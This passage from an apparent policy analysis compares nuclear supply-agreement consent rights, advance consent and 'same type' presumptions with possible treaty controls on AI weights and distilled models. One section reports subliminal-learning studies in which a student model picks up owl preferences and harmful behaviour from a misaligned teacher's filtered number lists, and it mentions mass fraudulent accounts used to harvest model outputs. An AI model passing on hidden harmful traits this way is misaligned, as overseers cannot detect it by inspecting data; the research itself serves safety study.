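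The storage condition is narrower, covering only plutonium "recovered from" supplied material or from material used in a supplied reactor. If a country uses American fuel to irradiate domestic uranium in a domestic reactor, it recovers the plutonium from its own uranium, so the storage condition does not apply, although the retransfer and reprocessing conditions do. In an AI treaty, "recovered from" would leave out student models trained by distillation, as would "produced in".

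Section 123a does not specify how many generations of material it covers. Plutonium that a country makes using earlier plutonium from American fuel fits the wording, and nothing in the section limits it to one step. The IAEA's rule is clearer on this point, and so are some other supply agreements. The *Agreement between the Government of Japan and the European Atomic Energy Community* covers special fissionable material derived "by one or more processes" from the use of a complete reactor supplied by one side. It covers what the recipient makes with other equipment only if the two sides agree in writing before the transfer.

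The seventh condition is the broadest because it also covers any material "used in" a supplied reactor. A country needs US approval to reprocess its own uranium fuel after burning it in an American reactor. A similar clause for AI chips would require a company that had once run its own model on the supplied chips to get the supplier's approval before fine-tuning that model.

### What a recipient has to ask for

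The details of each condition vary by agreement. The U.S. and Japanese governments' *Agreement for Cooperation* (1987), which took effect in July 1988, is a useful example because Japan has reprocessed so much of its fuel. Most of the agreement's duties apply to both countries, so the United States would also need Japan's consent before passing on something Japan had supplied.

Under the US-Japan agreement, supplied material and the plutonium made from it may go to anyone in Japan whom the Japanese government has authorized. Japan needs US consent before sending the material abroad, reprocessing it, or changing the "form or content" of plutonium, highly enriched uranium or used fuel, which includes making separated plutonium into new fuel. Burning fuel in a reactor also changes its content, so the agreement permits irradiation without a request. It also permits uranium enrichment to less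 than 20 percent.

Japan may store separated plutonium only in a facility that the US and Japanese governments have agreed on. A utility doesn't need this agreement to keep used fuel that still contains plutonium in its own storage pool.

A Japanese utility that wanted to recycle fuel through France therefore needed US agreement to ship the used fuel for reprocessing, to bring the plutonium back to Japan and store it, and to have a plant make it into new fuel. The utility could burn the new fuel without further agreement, but would need agreement again to reprocess it.

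The right to demand return differs from consent rights because the supplier takes the initiative. Section 123a requires agreements to give the supplier this right if the recipient tests a nuclear device or ends an IAEA safeguards agreement. The agreement with Japan adds other grounds, including a breach of the consent provisions and a serious violation of IAEA safeguards. The supplier must consult the other government and consider the economic effects before using the right, and it must pay fair market value for what it takes back.

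Returning plutonium leaves the recipient with less of it, but a recipient could return an AI model's weights and still keep copies. The supplier would gain nothing from the return because it would already have the weights, and it would need some way to check that the recipient had deleted every copy and every model made from them.

A recipient cannot get the ban on military use lifted by requesting it. The ban covers nuclear explosives, research on them and "any other military purpose", including submarine fuel. The agreement with Japan goes slightly further than the statute by extending the ban to Japan's own nuclear material if Japan has used it in supplied equipment. A similar condition on AI weights would forbid fine-tuning them for military use, regardless of how much compute the fine-tuning took.

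### Subsequent arrangements

Before 1978, US officials granted requests for retransfer and reprocessing "almost as a matter of course", according to a law journal article quoted in Greenberg's *U.S. Law, Advance Consents for Reprocessing and the "Timely Warning" Standard* (2019). Congress responded with section 131 of the Atomic Energy Act, which sets out how the government must approve "subsequent arrangements", meaning government decisions that carry out an existing supply agreement.

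The Secretary of Energy decides whether to consent, but needs the agreement of the Secretary of State and must consult the Secretary of Defense and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The Energy Department then publishes a notice in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, with a written finding that the arrangement will not harm US defense and security. The arrangement cannot take effect until at least 15 days after the notice. If any of the four agencies thinks the arrangement might contribute significantly to proliferation, the State Department must also write an unclassified assessment.

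Reprocessing involves extra steps. The Secretary of Energy has to report to the foreign affairs committees of both houses of Congress before approving any of the following:

- the transfer of material to a third country for reprocessing
- the reprocessing itself
- a later transfer of more than 500 grams of the resulting plutonium

The secretary must then wait 15 days when Congress is in session, or 15 calendar days in an emergency. Section 131 gives Congress no vote on these approvals, but the delay gives members time to object or pass a law.

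The 500-gram limit is one-sixteenth of the IAEA's significant quantity of plutonium, 8 kilograms. Transfers at or below the limit still need US consent and a published notice, but not a report to Congress. The section sets no period over which officials must add shipments together, so sixteen 500-gram transfers could in principle move enough plutonium for a weapon without a report.

### The timely warning test

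For some approvals, the secretaries of energy and state must also both conclude that the approval will not significantly increase the risk of proliferation. This requirement covers reprocessing at plants that, before March 10, 1978, had neither handled power-reactor fuel nor received US approval to do so. It also covers transfers of more than 500 grams of plutonium from those plants to states without nuclear weapons. For older plants, the Secretary of Energy only has to "attempt to ensure" comparable conditions.

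In judging the risk, the secretaries must give "foremost consideration" to whether the United States would have "timely warning" of a diversion, well before the country could turn the material into a bomb. GAO's *B-219816* (1988), a legal opinion requested by Senator John Glenn, describes how Leonard Weiss, a Senate staff member, broke this down into intervals:

warning time = conversion time − detection time.

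Conversion time is how long the country would need to turn the diverted material into a weapon. Detection time is how long it would take to discover the diversion. The warning is timely if the time left between detection and conversion is longer than the reaction time, which is how long the United States needs to organize an effective diplomatic response.

Suppose that detecting a diversion takes one week and responding takes four. If a country diverts plutonium in used fuel and needs three months (about 13 weeks) to make a weapon, the warning time is 12 weeks, which is enough. If it diverts a pure plutonium compound and needs only three weeks, the warning time is two weeks, which is too short. But if intelligence agencies learn of this second plan six weeks before the diversion, the detection time is minus six weeks and the warning time becomes nine weeks.

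That last possibility explains much of the disagreement over the test. All sides agreed that conversion time was a technical matter and that reaction time depended partly on politics. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission thought Congress intended an essentially technical test, while the Energy Department also weighed other factors. GAO concluded that the law allowed nontechnical factors as long as they did not replace the technical assessment. It also criticized the department's reports on two plutonium transfers, to Switzerland and Japan, for having too little analysis to show whether officials had made that assessment properly.

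The IAEA has a less demanding goal, "timely detection", which Greenberg describes as discovering a diversion within the conversion time. If conversion took three weeks and inspectors discovered the diversion on the twentieth day, they would have met that goal, but diplomats would have one day to respond.

### Japan's advance consent

Under case-by-case consent, the recipient requests approval for each shipment or batch, and US officials assess the request under the conditions at the time. Under advance consent, officials approve a whole program for years ahead, and the recipient normally only has to notify them of what it does.

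Japan was the first country to go through the section 131 procedure. According to Kerr and Nikitin, the Energy Department told Congress in August 1978 that Japan wanted to send used fuel to the United Kingdom for reprocessing. The department approved the request, and the two countries made similar arrangements for the next ten years.

The Reagan administration announced in 1982 that it would offer long-term approvals to some countries. Sweden and Norway received 30-year consents in 1984, and Finland soon afterwards. The consents let these countries send used fuel to named plants in Britain and France, but the countries still needed separate US approval to bring the plutonium home.

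The United States gave Japan much broader consent. An implementing agreement allowed Japan, for 30 years, to reprocess used fuel and store the plutonium at listed plants in Japan. It could also send fuel to plants in Britain and France and have the plutonium returned. Japan could add plants to the list, including ones not yet built, by notifying the United States. In testimony against the agreement, the Wisconsin Project's *Proposed Nuclear Trade Agreement with Japan* estimated that US consent rights then covered more than 80 percent of Japan's plutonium.

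The United States kept the right to suspend its consent, but only in "the most extreme circumstance" and after a decision at the highest level of government. Any suspension had to be as limited and short as possible.

### Whether advance consent gives the right away

In *B-230201* (1988), an opinion for the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, Congress's auditor, GAO, concluded that the agreement with Japan did not meet the law's conditions on retransfer and reprocessing or its timely warning test. GAO argued that nobody could be confident that Japan's technical abilities, the quality of safeguards and relations between the two countries would still allow timely warning decades later. The agreement also removed the regular reports through which Congress could oversee each decision.

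Greenberg reads the law more strictly, as ruling out advance consent altogether. He argues that an agreement that permits reprocessing from the start has the same effect as one that never required approval. He also notes that under section 131, officials must compare the risk with the level "at the time that approval is requested". They can do that for a shipment this year, but not for one 30 years from now.

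President Reagan made the opposing case in his message sending the agreement to Congress (Reagan Library, 1987). He said reprocessing in Japan would have to keep meeting the criteria in US law, including those on safeguards and physical protection. He argued that Japan, a close ally and a member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, needed to plan its energy supply on predictable terms. Reagan also noted that the 1978 law had a second aim, to confirm that the United States was a reliable supplier.

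Officials accepted that Japan had enough material for a bomb and could obtain much of the technology. But they argued that Japan would have to reassign key staff and acquire specialized equipment from abroad, which would give the United States warning.

The wording of the law does not fully support either side. Section 131 refers to arrangements made "under" a supply agreement, which suggests separate, later decisions. But GAO acknowledged that nothing in the law explicitly bans long-term approvals or requires a review of every request. It had also accepted the narrower consents for Sweden, Norway and Finland. For Japan, GAO proposed a compromise in which the agreement would set the conditions for reprocessing and officials would quickly approve individual requests that met them. Section 131 already provides for such faster reviews.

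Opponents failed to stop the policy of advance consent. A federal court dismissed a challenge to the Scandinavian agreements as a political question without ruling on whether they were legal. In March 1988, a Senate resolution against the agreement with Japan failed 53 to 30. A 1996 agreement with Euratom went further. According to Greenberg, it simply authorizes reprocessing at any plant Euratom chooses. He concedes that a court would now be unlikely to overturn advance consent, given how long Congress has accepted it.

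In practice, case-by-case and advance consent differ mainly in what happens when US officials do nothing. Fuel that needs case-by-case consent stays where it is until they approve the request, whereas reprocessing under advance consent continues until they decide to stop it, a decision they have to justify to an ally.

A shipment that ended in January 1993 illustrates the change. A Japanese ship carried 1.7 tons of plutonium oxide, derived from American-supplied fuel, from France to Japan. This was enough for more than 150 weapons by the IAEA's measure. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (1993) reported that six US agencies reviewed the transport plan and found that it met the agreement's requirements. But the United States could have halted the shipment only by determining that it threatened national security and would significantly increase the risk of proliferation.

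Suppliers of AI models would have a stronger reason than nuclear suppliers to give advance consent, because they could not review thousands of fine-tunes one at a time. They could approve broad categories, such as medical or educational uses, and keep the right to suspend that approval. Suspension would be a weaker remedy than it is for plutonium, because a government can stop a reprocessing plant and leave the remaining used fuel untouched, while a recipient that already holds the weights can continue fine-tuning copies in secret.

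### India's advance consent

India also wanted long-term consent, partly as a sign of its status as an advanced nuclear state. The United States resisted at first because a 1982 policy had limited such consent to Europe and Japan, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Moving Forward on the U.S.-India Nuclear Deal* (2010). In 2008, the United States agreed in principle to let India reprocess material supplied under their new agreement. The consent would take effect only after India had built a dedicated plant under IAEA safeguards and the two governments had agreed on procedures.

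The United States and India then disagreed about those procedures. The Hindu reported that the United States wanted to cover one plant and keep broad grounds for suspension, while India wanted several plants and narrow grounds. The resulting *Arrangements and Procedures*, which the two governments signed in July 2010, covers two new plants and any later expansion of them. Congress had 30 days of session to block the arrangement but did not.

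When India has established a reprocessing plant, it must notify the United States and confirm that it has agreed safeguards with the IAEA. The United States then has 30 days to reply, but may only acknowledge receipt, so it has no second opportunity to refuse. India does not have to ask each time it reprocesses fuel, and the consent lasts for the supply agreement's 40 years, as the Arms Control Association's *India, U.S. Agree on Terms for Reprocessing* explains.

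Either government can suspend the arrangement only if continued reprocessing would seriously threaten its national security or the physical protection of the plant or the material there, and only if suspension is unavoidable. A suspension lasts no more than three months unless the government that ordered it gives specific reasons for extending it. After six months, the two governments must discuss compensation for the damage to India's economy.

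The arrangement took effect in September 2010. When a minister, V. Narayanasamy, later answered a question about it in parliament, India had not yet decided where to build the plants. Varnum counts the consent the US gave India, Japan and Euratom among the precedents that encouraged South Korea to ask for similar terms.

### Australia's consent rights

Other suppliers have consent rights too. Australia's customers must get its consent before transferring Australian-obligated material to another country, enriching uranium to 20 percent or more, or reprocessing used fuel. Like the United States, Australia has given some customers long-term consent to reprocess.

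US and Australian consent rights differ mainly because the two countries sell different things. Australia exports uranium, so its rights depend on where the fuel came from. The United States also exports reactors, so it can have consent rights over plutonium made entirely from another country's uranium. If a Japanese utility burns Australian uranium in an American-supplied reactor, both governments have rights over the plutonium. The US agreement with Japan allows for this overlap, since the two governments may agree to let another supplier with equivalent rights exercise them.

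A supplier gets these rights only if it makes the sale. Ford (2019), then a US assistant secretary of state, warned in the speech *A New Approach to Civil Nuclear Cooperation Policy* that the United States gains no nonproliferation benefit from its conditions if a customer buys from a competitor with looser ones. AI suppliers would have the same problem if developers could start from another country's published weights.

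### Consent and verification

A consent right lets a supplier refuse retransfer or reprocessing in advance, while IAEA safeguards are meant to detect diversion of nuclear material. Under comprehensive safeguards, the IAEA has no veto over reprocessing. The United States can refuse consent for any reason its agreement allows, but it usually depends on IAEA inspectors to find out whether the recipient has complied.

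Plutonium can come under both systems, either one, or neither:

| | US consent right | No US consent right |
|---|---|---|
| **IAEA safeguards** | Plutonium in Japan from American-supplied fuel | Plutonium in Japan from fuel and a reactor with no US conditions |
| **No IAEA safeguards** | Plutonium from American-supplied fuel in a nuclear-weapon state, at a site the IAEA does not inspect | Plutonium from India's own uranium in reactors outside safeguards |

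The agreements with Japan and India separate the two roles. If the IAEA stops applying safeguards in Japan, the US and Japanese governments must restore them or arrange equivalent checks of their own. At India's planned reprocessing plants, the IAEA can ask for its own laboratory, and the operator must empty the process lines every year so that inspectors can measure the contents. US officials may visit only to discuss physical protection, once within six months of opening and then once every five years.

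A bill introduced in Congress in 2011 would have blurred this division by requiring foreign companies to obtain US consent before letting third parties into facilities that used American technology. According to Varnum, the Obama administration objected that this would have given the United States a right to approve IAEA inspectors in other countries.

An AI supplier could write a consent right into a contract today, without a treaty or an inspectorate. The contract could forbid a customer to fine-tune the weights for military use or pass them to an ally without the supplier's consent. But a government that ignored this term would need only a copy of the weights and some chips, and the supplier would have no inspectors to detect the breach.

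## Transferred know-how, copied plants and distilled models

A country that knows how to build centrifuges can build and run an enrichment plant with its own steel and uranium, without any supplied parts or material that would trigger the rules on produced material. A distilled model raises the same difficulty because it contains none of its teacher's weights. A treaty could cover it with the words "by the use of", but someone would still have to prove that the teacher was used. Nuclear suppliers faced this problem in the 1970s, and some responded by presuming that similar plants were copies.

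### Sensitive nuclear technology

US law defines "sensitive nuclear technology" as non-public information important to designing, building, operating or maintaining an enrichment, reprocessing or heavy-water plant. (Heavy water lets a reactor run on natural uranium, so a country can make plutonium without enriching uranium.) The definition includes information built into equipment, so a country that takes apart a supplied machine and copies it has used sensitive nuclear technology, even if it never received a drawing.

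The ninth condition of section 123a in the U.S. Code applies all the section's other requirements to any special fissionable material or nuclear facility that the recipient produces or builds "by or through the use of" the transferred technology. If an American company supplied the design of a reprocessing plant and the recipient built the plant on its own, the recipient would need U.S. approval to reprocess fuel there or to send the separated plutonium abroad.

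The condition has no time limit, but it includes no presumption about which plants used the information, so the United States would have to show that a particular plant did. Officials decide before an export whether the information is sensitive. The Department of Energy's *Office of Arms Control and Nonproliferation Nuclear Information Export Policy* (1995) describes guidelines that staff had used since 1986 to make that decision case by case.

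### Plants of the same type

In 1975, West Germany agreed to sell reactors, along with enrichment and reprocessing technology, to Brazil, which had not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In the State Department's *Telegram 5604 From the Embassy in the Federal Republic of Germany*, US diplomats reported telling German officials that the sale could give Brazil direct access to weapons-usable material.

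The safeguards agreement that followed, published by the IAEA as *Texte de l'Accord de garanties du 26 février 1976* (1976), forbade military use of plants based on transferred information and of material from those plants, including later generations of that material. The supplying government had to describe the information to the IAEA if it concerned fuel-grade nuclear compounds, reactors and other nuclear plants, enrichment, fuel fabrication or reprocessing. For the next 20 years, any plant in the receiving country that used essentially the same physical or chemical process counted as based on that information.

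France's agreement with Pakistan, in the IAEA's *The Text of the Safeguards Agreement of 18 March 1976* (1976), has a similar clause for reprocessing plants that use solvent extraction. Solvent extraction is the standard method, so the clause would have covered almost any plant Pakistan was likely to build. But the two governments left the length of the period "to be agreed upon". France also attached safeguards to the use of its information in South Korea and South Africa, according to the IAEA's *The Text of the Safeguards Agreement of 22 September 1975* and *France-International Atomic Energy Agency-South Africa* (1977).

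In January 1978, 15 governments in the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members agree on common export conditions, sent the IAEA their first guidelines. The IAEA's *Communication Received from Certain Member States Regarding Guidelines for the Export* (1978) reproduces them. A recipient of enrichment, reprocessing or heavy-water technology had to accept safeguards on any plant "of the same type" that it built during an agreed period of at least 20 years. The guidelines applied "a conclusive presumption" that any such plant built in that period used the transferred technology. An annex lists eight types, including centrifuge enrichment and solvent-extraction reprocessing.

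The guidelines and the Brazilian agreement start the 20 years at different points. Suppose a supplier transfers centrifuge designs and notifies the IAEA in 1980, and the recipient opens its first centrifuge plant in 1990 and a second in 2005. Under the Brazilian wording, the presumption ends in 2000 and does not cover the second plant. Under the guidelines, the period runs from the first plant's opening, so the presumption lasts until at least 2010 and covers both plants.

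The guidelines were a political commitment, and Belgium, Japan and Switzerland each told the IAEA that they did not yet have the laws they needed to apply the technology rules fully.

### The burden of proof

Without a presumption, a supplier that wants a new plant inspected has to prove that the recipient's engineers used its information. Under a rebuttable presumption, the recipient has to prove that they did not. Under a conclusive presumption, evidence of independent work makes no difference. The supplier only has to show that it transferred the technology, that the new plant is of the same type and that the plant started operating within the period.

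The 1978 guidelines do not explain why the suppliers chose the strictest version, but the practical reasons are fairly clear. Engineers can memorize a design, redraw it or teach it to colleagues who have never seen the original. They can change a machine's dimensions and materials but keep the idea that made it work. Inspectors can see that a plant contains centrifuges, but not where the engineers learned to build them. Most of the evidence for that is in the recipient's files and its employees' memories.

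The suppliers accepted that a conclusive presumption will sometimes be wrong, but an error has limited consequences. A state that developed its own centrifuges after buying foreign ones must keep the new plant peaceful, protect it and let inspectors in, but it may still run the plant.

After the period ends, the supplier can still identify a plant as using its technology, in consultation with the recipient, but it again needs evidence. Under the agreement with Brazil, the two governments must report any disagreement over a plant to the IAEA at once, and either can take an unresolved dispute to a tribunal whose decisions are binding. The drafters evidently expected know-how to last longer than the equipment, because the agreement comes back into force if it has lapsed and a country then builds a plant with the transferred information.

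### Whether anyone used the presumption

There appears to be no public record of a supplier or the IAEA using the presumption to bring a plant under safeguards against the recipient's wishes. Few occasions to do so arose. South Korea gave up its French reprocessing plant in 1976 under US pressure, and France withdrew from the Pakistani project in 1978, after passing on much of the design. Pakistan later separated plutonium at plants outside safeguards, but it is not clear that France and Pakistan had ever agreed on the period in which the presumption would apply.

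A presumption based on the German nozzle technology also did not cover the centrifuges that Brazil's navy developed in secret, because centrifuges use a different physical process. The German process forced uranium gas through curved nozzles at high speed. In 1987, Brazil's government announced that it had enriched uranium with the centrifuges. According to the IAEA's *The Text of the Safeguards Agreement of 26 February 1976*, a protocol of October 1998 suspended safeguards under the German agreement. By then, Brazil had accepted comprehensive safeguards.

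The presumption also applies only if a supplier transferred the technology under an agreement. Pakistan's centrifuge program began with designs that A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, took from the Netherlands, where he had worked for a contractor to a European enrichment company. Pakistan had made no commitments about those designs.

### What the current guidelines keep

The first major revision of the guidelines, in the IAEA's *Communication Received from Certain Member States Regarding Guidelines for the Export* (1992), kept the presumption. Around that time, according to *Pages 80-81 from FCO 177-1350* (2023), an archive's summary of official correspondence, one letter writer argued that information about listed equipment could be more important to proliferators than the equipment itself. The IAEA's *Nuclear Transfers* (1995) extended the controls to technology for every item on the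 suppliers' list. Its new definition of technology covers training, skills and "working knowledge" as well as documents, but excludes basic research and anything in the public domain.

The IAEA's *Communications Received from Certain Member States Regarding Guidelines for the Export* (2000) still required safeguards on plants of the same type, but the requirement no longer appears in its *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Netherlands* (2011). The most likely reason is that suppliers had generally required comprehensive safeguards since 1992, which let inspectors visit a new enrichment plant regardless of whose design it follows.

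The Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Guidelines for Nuclear Transfers* (2023) keeps parts of the old approach. Suppliers should require their consent before a recipient passes on a sensitive plant "of the same type derived from" what they supplied. They should also seek a binding promise that no plant based on their enrichment technology will enrich uranium above 20 percent. For established enrichment methods, they should avoid handing over design and manufacturing technology, and should supply equipment under conditions that "do not permit or enable replication". The separate *Guidelines for Transfers of Nuclear-Related Dual-Use Equipment, Materials, Software, and Related Technology* extends the consent requirement for retransfers to cover "any replica".

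Suppliers have moved from presuming that a recipient copied a plant to making the plant hard to copy. AI companies do something similar when they keep a model's weights and sell its answers through an online service. But a customer can use those answers to train another model, while a customer who buys enriched uranium can't learn from it how to build a centrifuge.

### How much ability a student gains

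The most useful public figures are the results DeepSeek published in January 2025 from its distillation of R1. Most of the training examples were worked solutions that R1 helped write. The table gives the percentage of questions each model answered correctly on a mathematics competition (AIME 2024), graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) and programming problems (LiveCodeBench).

| Model | Mathematics | Science | Programming |
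|---|---|---|---|
| R1, the teacher (671 billion weights) | 79.8 | 71.5 | 65.9 |
| Student with 32 billion weights | 72.6 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Student with 7 billion weights | 55.5 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Student with 1.5 billion weights | 28.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| 32-billion model trained by trial and error, without R1's answers | 47.0 | 55.0 | 40.2 |

The largest student in the table has about a twentieth of the teacher's weights but reached 91 percent of the teacher's score in mathematics and 87 percent in the other two subjects. The smallest gained much less, and its science score is not far above the 25 percent expected from guessing on four-option questions.

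The last row is the best evidence that R1's answers themselves transferred ability. DeepSeek trained the same 32-billion-parameter base model by reinforcement learning for more than 10,000 steps, rewarding correct solutions. The resulting model performed well below the student trained on R1's answers.

These scores do not separate what a student learned from what it could already do. Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) give a before-and-after comparison in *s1: Simple test-time scaling*. They fine-tuned an Alibaba model with 32 billion weights on only 1,000 questions, with reasoning and answers from a Google model. A simple measure of the transfer is

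share of the gap closed = (student after − student before) ÷ (teacher − student before).

On the 30 questions of AIME 2024, the student solved 8 before the training and 15 afterwards, while the teacher solved 18. The training therefore closed 70 percent of the gap, but this estimate is rough because one question more or less would change it by 10 percentage points. The student solved 17 with a technique that made it reason for longer. The training took 26 minutes on 16 chips, which would cost about $14 at $2 per chip-hour.

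The examples probably taught the student to use mathematics it already knew, by working through problems at length and checking its steps, since so few could hardly have taught it the subject from nothing. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) found that models trained on ChatGPT's outputs copied its confident style but improved little on tasks that their training examples did not cover. *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners* (Li, Yue and colleagues, 2025) found that models with up to 3 billion weights often learned more from short solutions, or from a weaker teacher, than from a strong teacher's long solutions.

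The student model's starting point matters as much as the teacher model. Nuclear know-how is similar, since centrifuge drawings are more useful to a country that already has precision engineers.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A student model can also pick up traits that its training data does not appear to contain. In *Subliminal Learning* (July 2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues instructed a model to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They removed any answer that was not a plain list, then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model on 10,000 of the rest. When asked for its favorite animal, the copy chose the owl 12 percent of the time before the training and more than 60 percent of the time afterwards. Training on numbers from a model without the instruction had no such effect.

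More worrying traits also passed this way. The researchers trained a teacher to behave harmfully and removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, from its lists. A student trained on the filtered lists gave harmful answers to almost 10 percent of ordinary open-ended questions, compared with less than 1 percent for students of normal teachers.

The effect mostly disappeared when the teacher and student came from different base models. A short calculation shows why a common starting point matters. Let *d* be the small change in weights that turned the starting model into the teacher, and let *J* describe how the outputs respond to each weight. The teacher's outputs then differ from the starting model's by about *Jd*. If the student starts from the same weights and takes one small training step of size η toward the teacher's outputs, its own weights change by about η*JᵀJd*. The overlap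 between the two changes is

*d* · (η*JᵀJd*) = η‖*Jd*‖² ≥ 0.

To a first approximation, the student therefore never moves away from the teacher, whatever the training data is about, but this is not guaranteed if the two started from different weights.

Abilities can also pass this way. In a small experiment, a student model trained only on pictures of random noise, learning to match extra outputs of its teacher that had no assigned meaning. It could then recognize more than half of a set of handwritten digits, compared with 10 percent by guessing, although it had never trained on a picture of a digit.

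Follow-up studies differ on how robust the effect is. *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* (Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues, 2025) traced it largely to a few tokens at which teachers with different preferences would have written different things. Rewording the prompts was usually enough to suppress it. But in *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov and colleagues, 2026), which used ordinary written answers instead of numbers, the trait passed between different models and survived even when another model had paraphrased every answer.

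Inspectors therefore could not clear a student model just by checking its training data for objectionable content. They would need to know which model generated the data and whether that model and the student were derived from the same earlier model.

### A presumption for AI

A derivative clause could adopt a milder form of the nuclear idea. If a developer had access to a declared model and later trained one with similar abilities, the clause would presume distillation unless the developer showed that it had trained the new model independently. This would go further than New York's deleted clause on distillation, which left the authorities to prove which model had been distilled.

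Knowing who had access to the original would narrow the list of possible copiers much less for AI models than it does in nuclear trade. Few countries have ever received enrichment technology, but almost any AI developer can buy answers from the leading models. Counting only developers that bought some minimum number of answers could shorten the list, but the minimum would have to be low, because Muennighoff and colleagues needed only 1,000 answers to train their model. Developers can also hide their purchases. Anthropic said in February 2026 that three Chinese companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models.

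"Same type" is even harder to apply to AI models. The nuclear list works because enrichment methods such as the centrifuge and the nozzle are visibly different. Most leading language models are made by broadly the same process, so a definition based on method would cover nearly all of them, while one based on test scores would cover any developer whose models reached similar scores.

The period would have to be much shorter than 20 years, since developers replace their models within months. It should probably run from the developer's last known access to the declared model, and restart if the developer trains on answers from a suspected student model. Otherwise, a developer could distill one model, wait for the period to end, and then use that model to train the next.

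### Two labs and the same public text

Suppose two companies train on the same public web pages, textbooks and code. The second has also bought answers from the first company's declared model, but only to compare products. Its own model reaches similar scores and makes similar mistakes. This is realistic. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models and found that, on one set of questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. If models chose at random among three wrong options, they would agree only a third of the time. The more accurate models made especially similar errors, even when different companies had built them.

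Similar scores are even weaker evidence. In March 2025, two months after R1 appeared, Alibaba released QwQ-32B, which scored 79.5 percent on AIME 2024 against R1's 79.8. Alibaba attributed the result to reinforcement learning. R1's weights were public, so a rule modeled on the nuclear definition of technology would not have covered them. But if R1 had been a closed, declared model and Alibaba had bought access to it, the presumption would have required Alibaba to prove that explanation.

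The choice of rule affects how many developers get away with distilling a model and how many are wrongly blamed for it. In an invented example, 50 developers had access to a declared model and now have comparable ones, but only 10 of them distilled it. A similarity test flags nine of the 10 and eight of the other 40. Inspectors can prove distillation in three cases. If developers must instead prove independence, two of those who distilled the model succeed with false records, and two of those who did not fail because their records are incomplete.

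| Rule | Distilled models covered | Independent models wrongly covered |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors must prove distillation | 3 of 10 | 0 of 40 |
| Rebuttable presumption | 7 of 10 | 2 of 40 |
| Conclusive presumption | 9 of 10 | 8 of 40 |

With these numbers, a conclusive presumption would cover almost as many innocent developers as guilty ones. A rebuttable presumption does better, but only because most honest developers could rebut it with good records. It would favor large companies and be unfair to anyone who trained a model before the treaty's record-keeping rules existed.

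The clause would also have to require something a developer can prove. Nobody who trains on trillions of tokens from the web can show that none of them came from a particular model. A developer could more reasonably show where its main datasets came from, which weights its training run started with, and that answers from the declared model made up less than a stated share of the data. Inspectors could check parts of this by repeating segments of the training. If the declared model's answers were watermarked, inspectors could also use traces of the watermark as evidence.

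The consequences should depend on the strength of the proof. If an unrebutted presumption only obliged the developer to declare its model and accept inspection, a mistake would take up time and expose some confidential information, much as it would for a state whose centrifuge plant was wrongly presumed to be a copy. If it also let the first company or its government refuse fine-tuning or transfer of the model, a mistake would give a competitor control over independent work. Inspectors should have to prove distillation before that right applies.

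## What safeguards in perpetuity mean and when they end

The presumption about copied enrichment and reprocessing plants lasted for a set number of years, but the duty to safeguard nuclear material has no end date. Kerr and Nikitin summarize the first condition of section 123a as a guarantee that safeguards on what the United States transfers "continue in perpetuity". The statute instead requires safeguards for as long as the material or equipment remains under the recipient's jurisdiction or control, "irrespective of the duration of other provisions in the agreement", and even if one government has ended the agreement. The same applies to plutonium that the recipient makes with the supplied items.

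A perpetual safeguards duty can still end, but only when something happens to the material. Radioactive decay is too slow to end it. Half of any stock of plutonium-239 remains after about 24,000 years, and the other half has become uranium-235, which a state can also use in a weapon.

### The agreements and the duty

The supply agreement sets how long two countries may trade, such as 40 years in the US agreement with India. The IAEA safeguards agreement gives inspectors the right to enter the country and check. The duty on a particular batch of material has its own duration, and it may begin decades after either agreement is signed, when a reactor makes the plutonium.

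Suppose a country signs 30-year supply and IAEA agreements in 1965. It imports uranium in 1970 and has separated 50 kilograms of plutonium from it by 1985. When both agreements expire in 1995, the plutonium is still in storage and as useful for weapons as it was in 1985. Whether inspectors may still visit the storage site depends on the type of agreement.

| Agreement | What ends it | Safeguards on produced plutonium afterwards |
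|---|---|---|
| Older item-specific agreement with a fixed term | The end date | Lapse, unless another agreement covers the plutonium |
| Item-specific agreement since 1974 | The end of safeguards on every covered item | None needed, because no covered plutonium is left |
| Comprehensive agreement | Usually the state's departure from the Non-Proliferation Treaty | No provision for them to continue |
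| Section 123 agreement since 1978 | The end date, or a government's decision to terminate | Continue under the recipient's guarantee |

### What the IAEA Board changed in 1973

The first row of the table follows from paragraph 26(f) of INFCIRC/66, under which the IAEA stops safeguarding material when the conditions in the safeguards agreement "no longer apply, by expiration of the agreement or otherwise". Paragraph 16 only recommended continuing safeguards on produced material, so a government could free its plutonium from safeguards by waiting for a fixed-term agreement to expire.

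*Legal Framework for IAEA Safeguards* (Rockwood, 2013) describes how the agency closed this gap. In 1973, its Board of Governors expressed concern about produced material that remained after an agreement had expired. GOV/1621, a Board document of August 20, 1973, covers the wording of the relevant clauses. Since 1974, the length of a new item-specific agreement has depended on how long the recipient actually uses the supplied items. Safeguards on those items, and on later generations of material made from them, continue until they end under the termination rules. Paragraph 26(f) is still in the text, but an agreement worded this way does not expire while it still covers any plutonium.

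Suppliers were discussing similar changes around this time. *Implementation of Article III of the non-proliferation treaty 1973* (2023), an archive's summary of diplomatic papers, reports that the Soviet Union supported "model provisions" for new safeguards agreements. Soviet diplomats also suggested ways to avoid a divisive debate and a formal vote in the Board. They wanted the IAEA's staff to insist on the new provisions in future agreements with states outside the treaty.

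The decision did not change agreements already in force, because the IAEA cannot amend a treaty with a state without that state's consent. According to Rockwood, most amendments to item-specific agreements have extended the agreements' duration.

Comprehensive agreements cover far more material, but their safeguards are less permanent. Those safeguards, including the ones on produced plutonium, end when the agreement does, which is generally when the state leaves the Non-Proliferation Treaty. A state may leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests.

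When a state accepts comprehensive safeguards, the IAEA suspends older item-specific agreements instead of terminating them. If a supplier is also a party to the older agreement, it must consent to the suspension. If the comprehensive agreement ends, the older one can apply again, but only to the items it covers and what the state has made with them.

### Survival clauses in US agreements

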